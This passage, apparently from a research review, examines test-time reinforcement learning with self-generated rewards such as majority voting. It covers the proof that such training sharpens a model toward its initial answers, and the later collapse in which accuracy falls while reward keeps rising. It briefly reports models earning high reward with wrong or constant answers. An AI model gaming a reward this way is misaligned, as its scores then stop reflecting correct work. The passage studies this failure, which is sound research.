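None of these scores depends on the answers to other questions. Under majority voting, He and colleagues show that fully optimizing the reward in one round changes the model's preference by a fixed amount:

new log odds of the majority answer = old log odds + 1/β

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behavior. Suppose the model starts by giving the electron claim a 0.59 probability of True. With β = 1, five rounds raise this to more than 0.99. If it starts at 0.41, five rounds raise the probability of False to more than 0.99 instead. The update has the same form as Bayes' rule, but the "evidence" is the model's existing preference, counted again in every round.

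He et al. prove that this process converges on the answer that was most common at the start, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every step makes it more probable. They extend the analysis to the other rewards and conclude that all of them sharpen the model's distribution toward outputs that were already likely.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the error in majority-vote labels into chance variation from taking too few samples and bias in the model's true majority answer. Taking more samples reduces only the chance variation, and the bias generally can't be detected without outside information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a majority vote discards all information about the less common answers, one of which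 may be correct.

### Early gains and later collapse

These rewards can still improve a model. *TTRL* reports that trained models became more accurate than the majority votes that had supplied their labels. Some majority answers must therefore have changed during training, but the convergence proof assumes that they don't.

Such changes seem to be uncommon when a model trains on one question at a time. He et al. trained a Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 math problems, using trajectory-level entropy. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not it was correct. In the other three, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong.

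However, training on one problem can affect others. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. Its answers to two unrelated problems went from wrong to correct. The model can't have learned a correct rule from the wrong answers, so the most likely explanation is that it became more confident in general, which helped on problems where it already leaned toward the correct answer.

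The gains disappear with longer training. On a set of about 17,000 math problems, majority voting at first matched training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings that He and colleagues found led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed within 40 steps, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer.

The number of problems also mattered. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model came to earn high rewards with wrong answers. Training on 32 problems chosen because their majority answers were wrong still improved scores on two separate math benchmarks.

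A reward can avoid this pattern if it adds information that the original answer lacked. He et al. had Qwen3 models check their own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, where checking is much easier than solving. The reward's accuracy dropped around step 200 but recovered, and the models kept improving. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

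### Why larger sets collapse

In extreme cases, the model ends up giving every question the same answer. Under majority voting, a model that always answers 7 earns the same reward as one that always answers correctly. The toy model of ICM also predicted constant labels in large sets, but its explanation doesn't apply here.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces the collapse to the weights that all questions share. In Ding's mathematical model, every question has a parameter of its own, and one shared parameter pushes all answers in the same direction. Each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal from N questions, while the shared parameter collects the signal from all of them. A larger set therefore gives a small common bias more time to grow before the individual answers become firm. Collapse begins at about

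N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

where δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, and G is smaller for models that start out more confident.

In simulations with λ = 0.1, three votes per question and an initial confidence of 62 percent, accuracy stayed near its starting level of 80 percent below a threshold of about 536 questions. Above that threshold, every question got the same answer and accuracy fell to chance. No run collapsed this way when the initial confidence was above 79 percent.

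Ding then trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. A version designed so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added such a parameter back. Predictions of which networks would collapse were less successful because measurements taken before training underestimated the risk.

Ding also tried a bonus for balanced answers, like the one in joint inference. It prevented constant answers in the Transformer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers settled into another pattern unrelated to the task. Joint inference may be less vulnerable to this failure, since its score also depends on whether the labels predict one another. However, Gadetsky and colleagues tested it on sets of only about 2,000 language examples.

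The warning about large sets therefore holds for rewards that score each question alone, though for a different reason. The predictions about evidence rates and context windows do not apply, because the model never reads one question's answer while scoring another. Most of the experiments use math problems, which have one correct answer and no obvious rival task. These rewards are untested on claims where truth and popular belief disagree, but the sharpening result suggests that the model would keep whichever answer it favored at the start for each claim.
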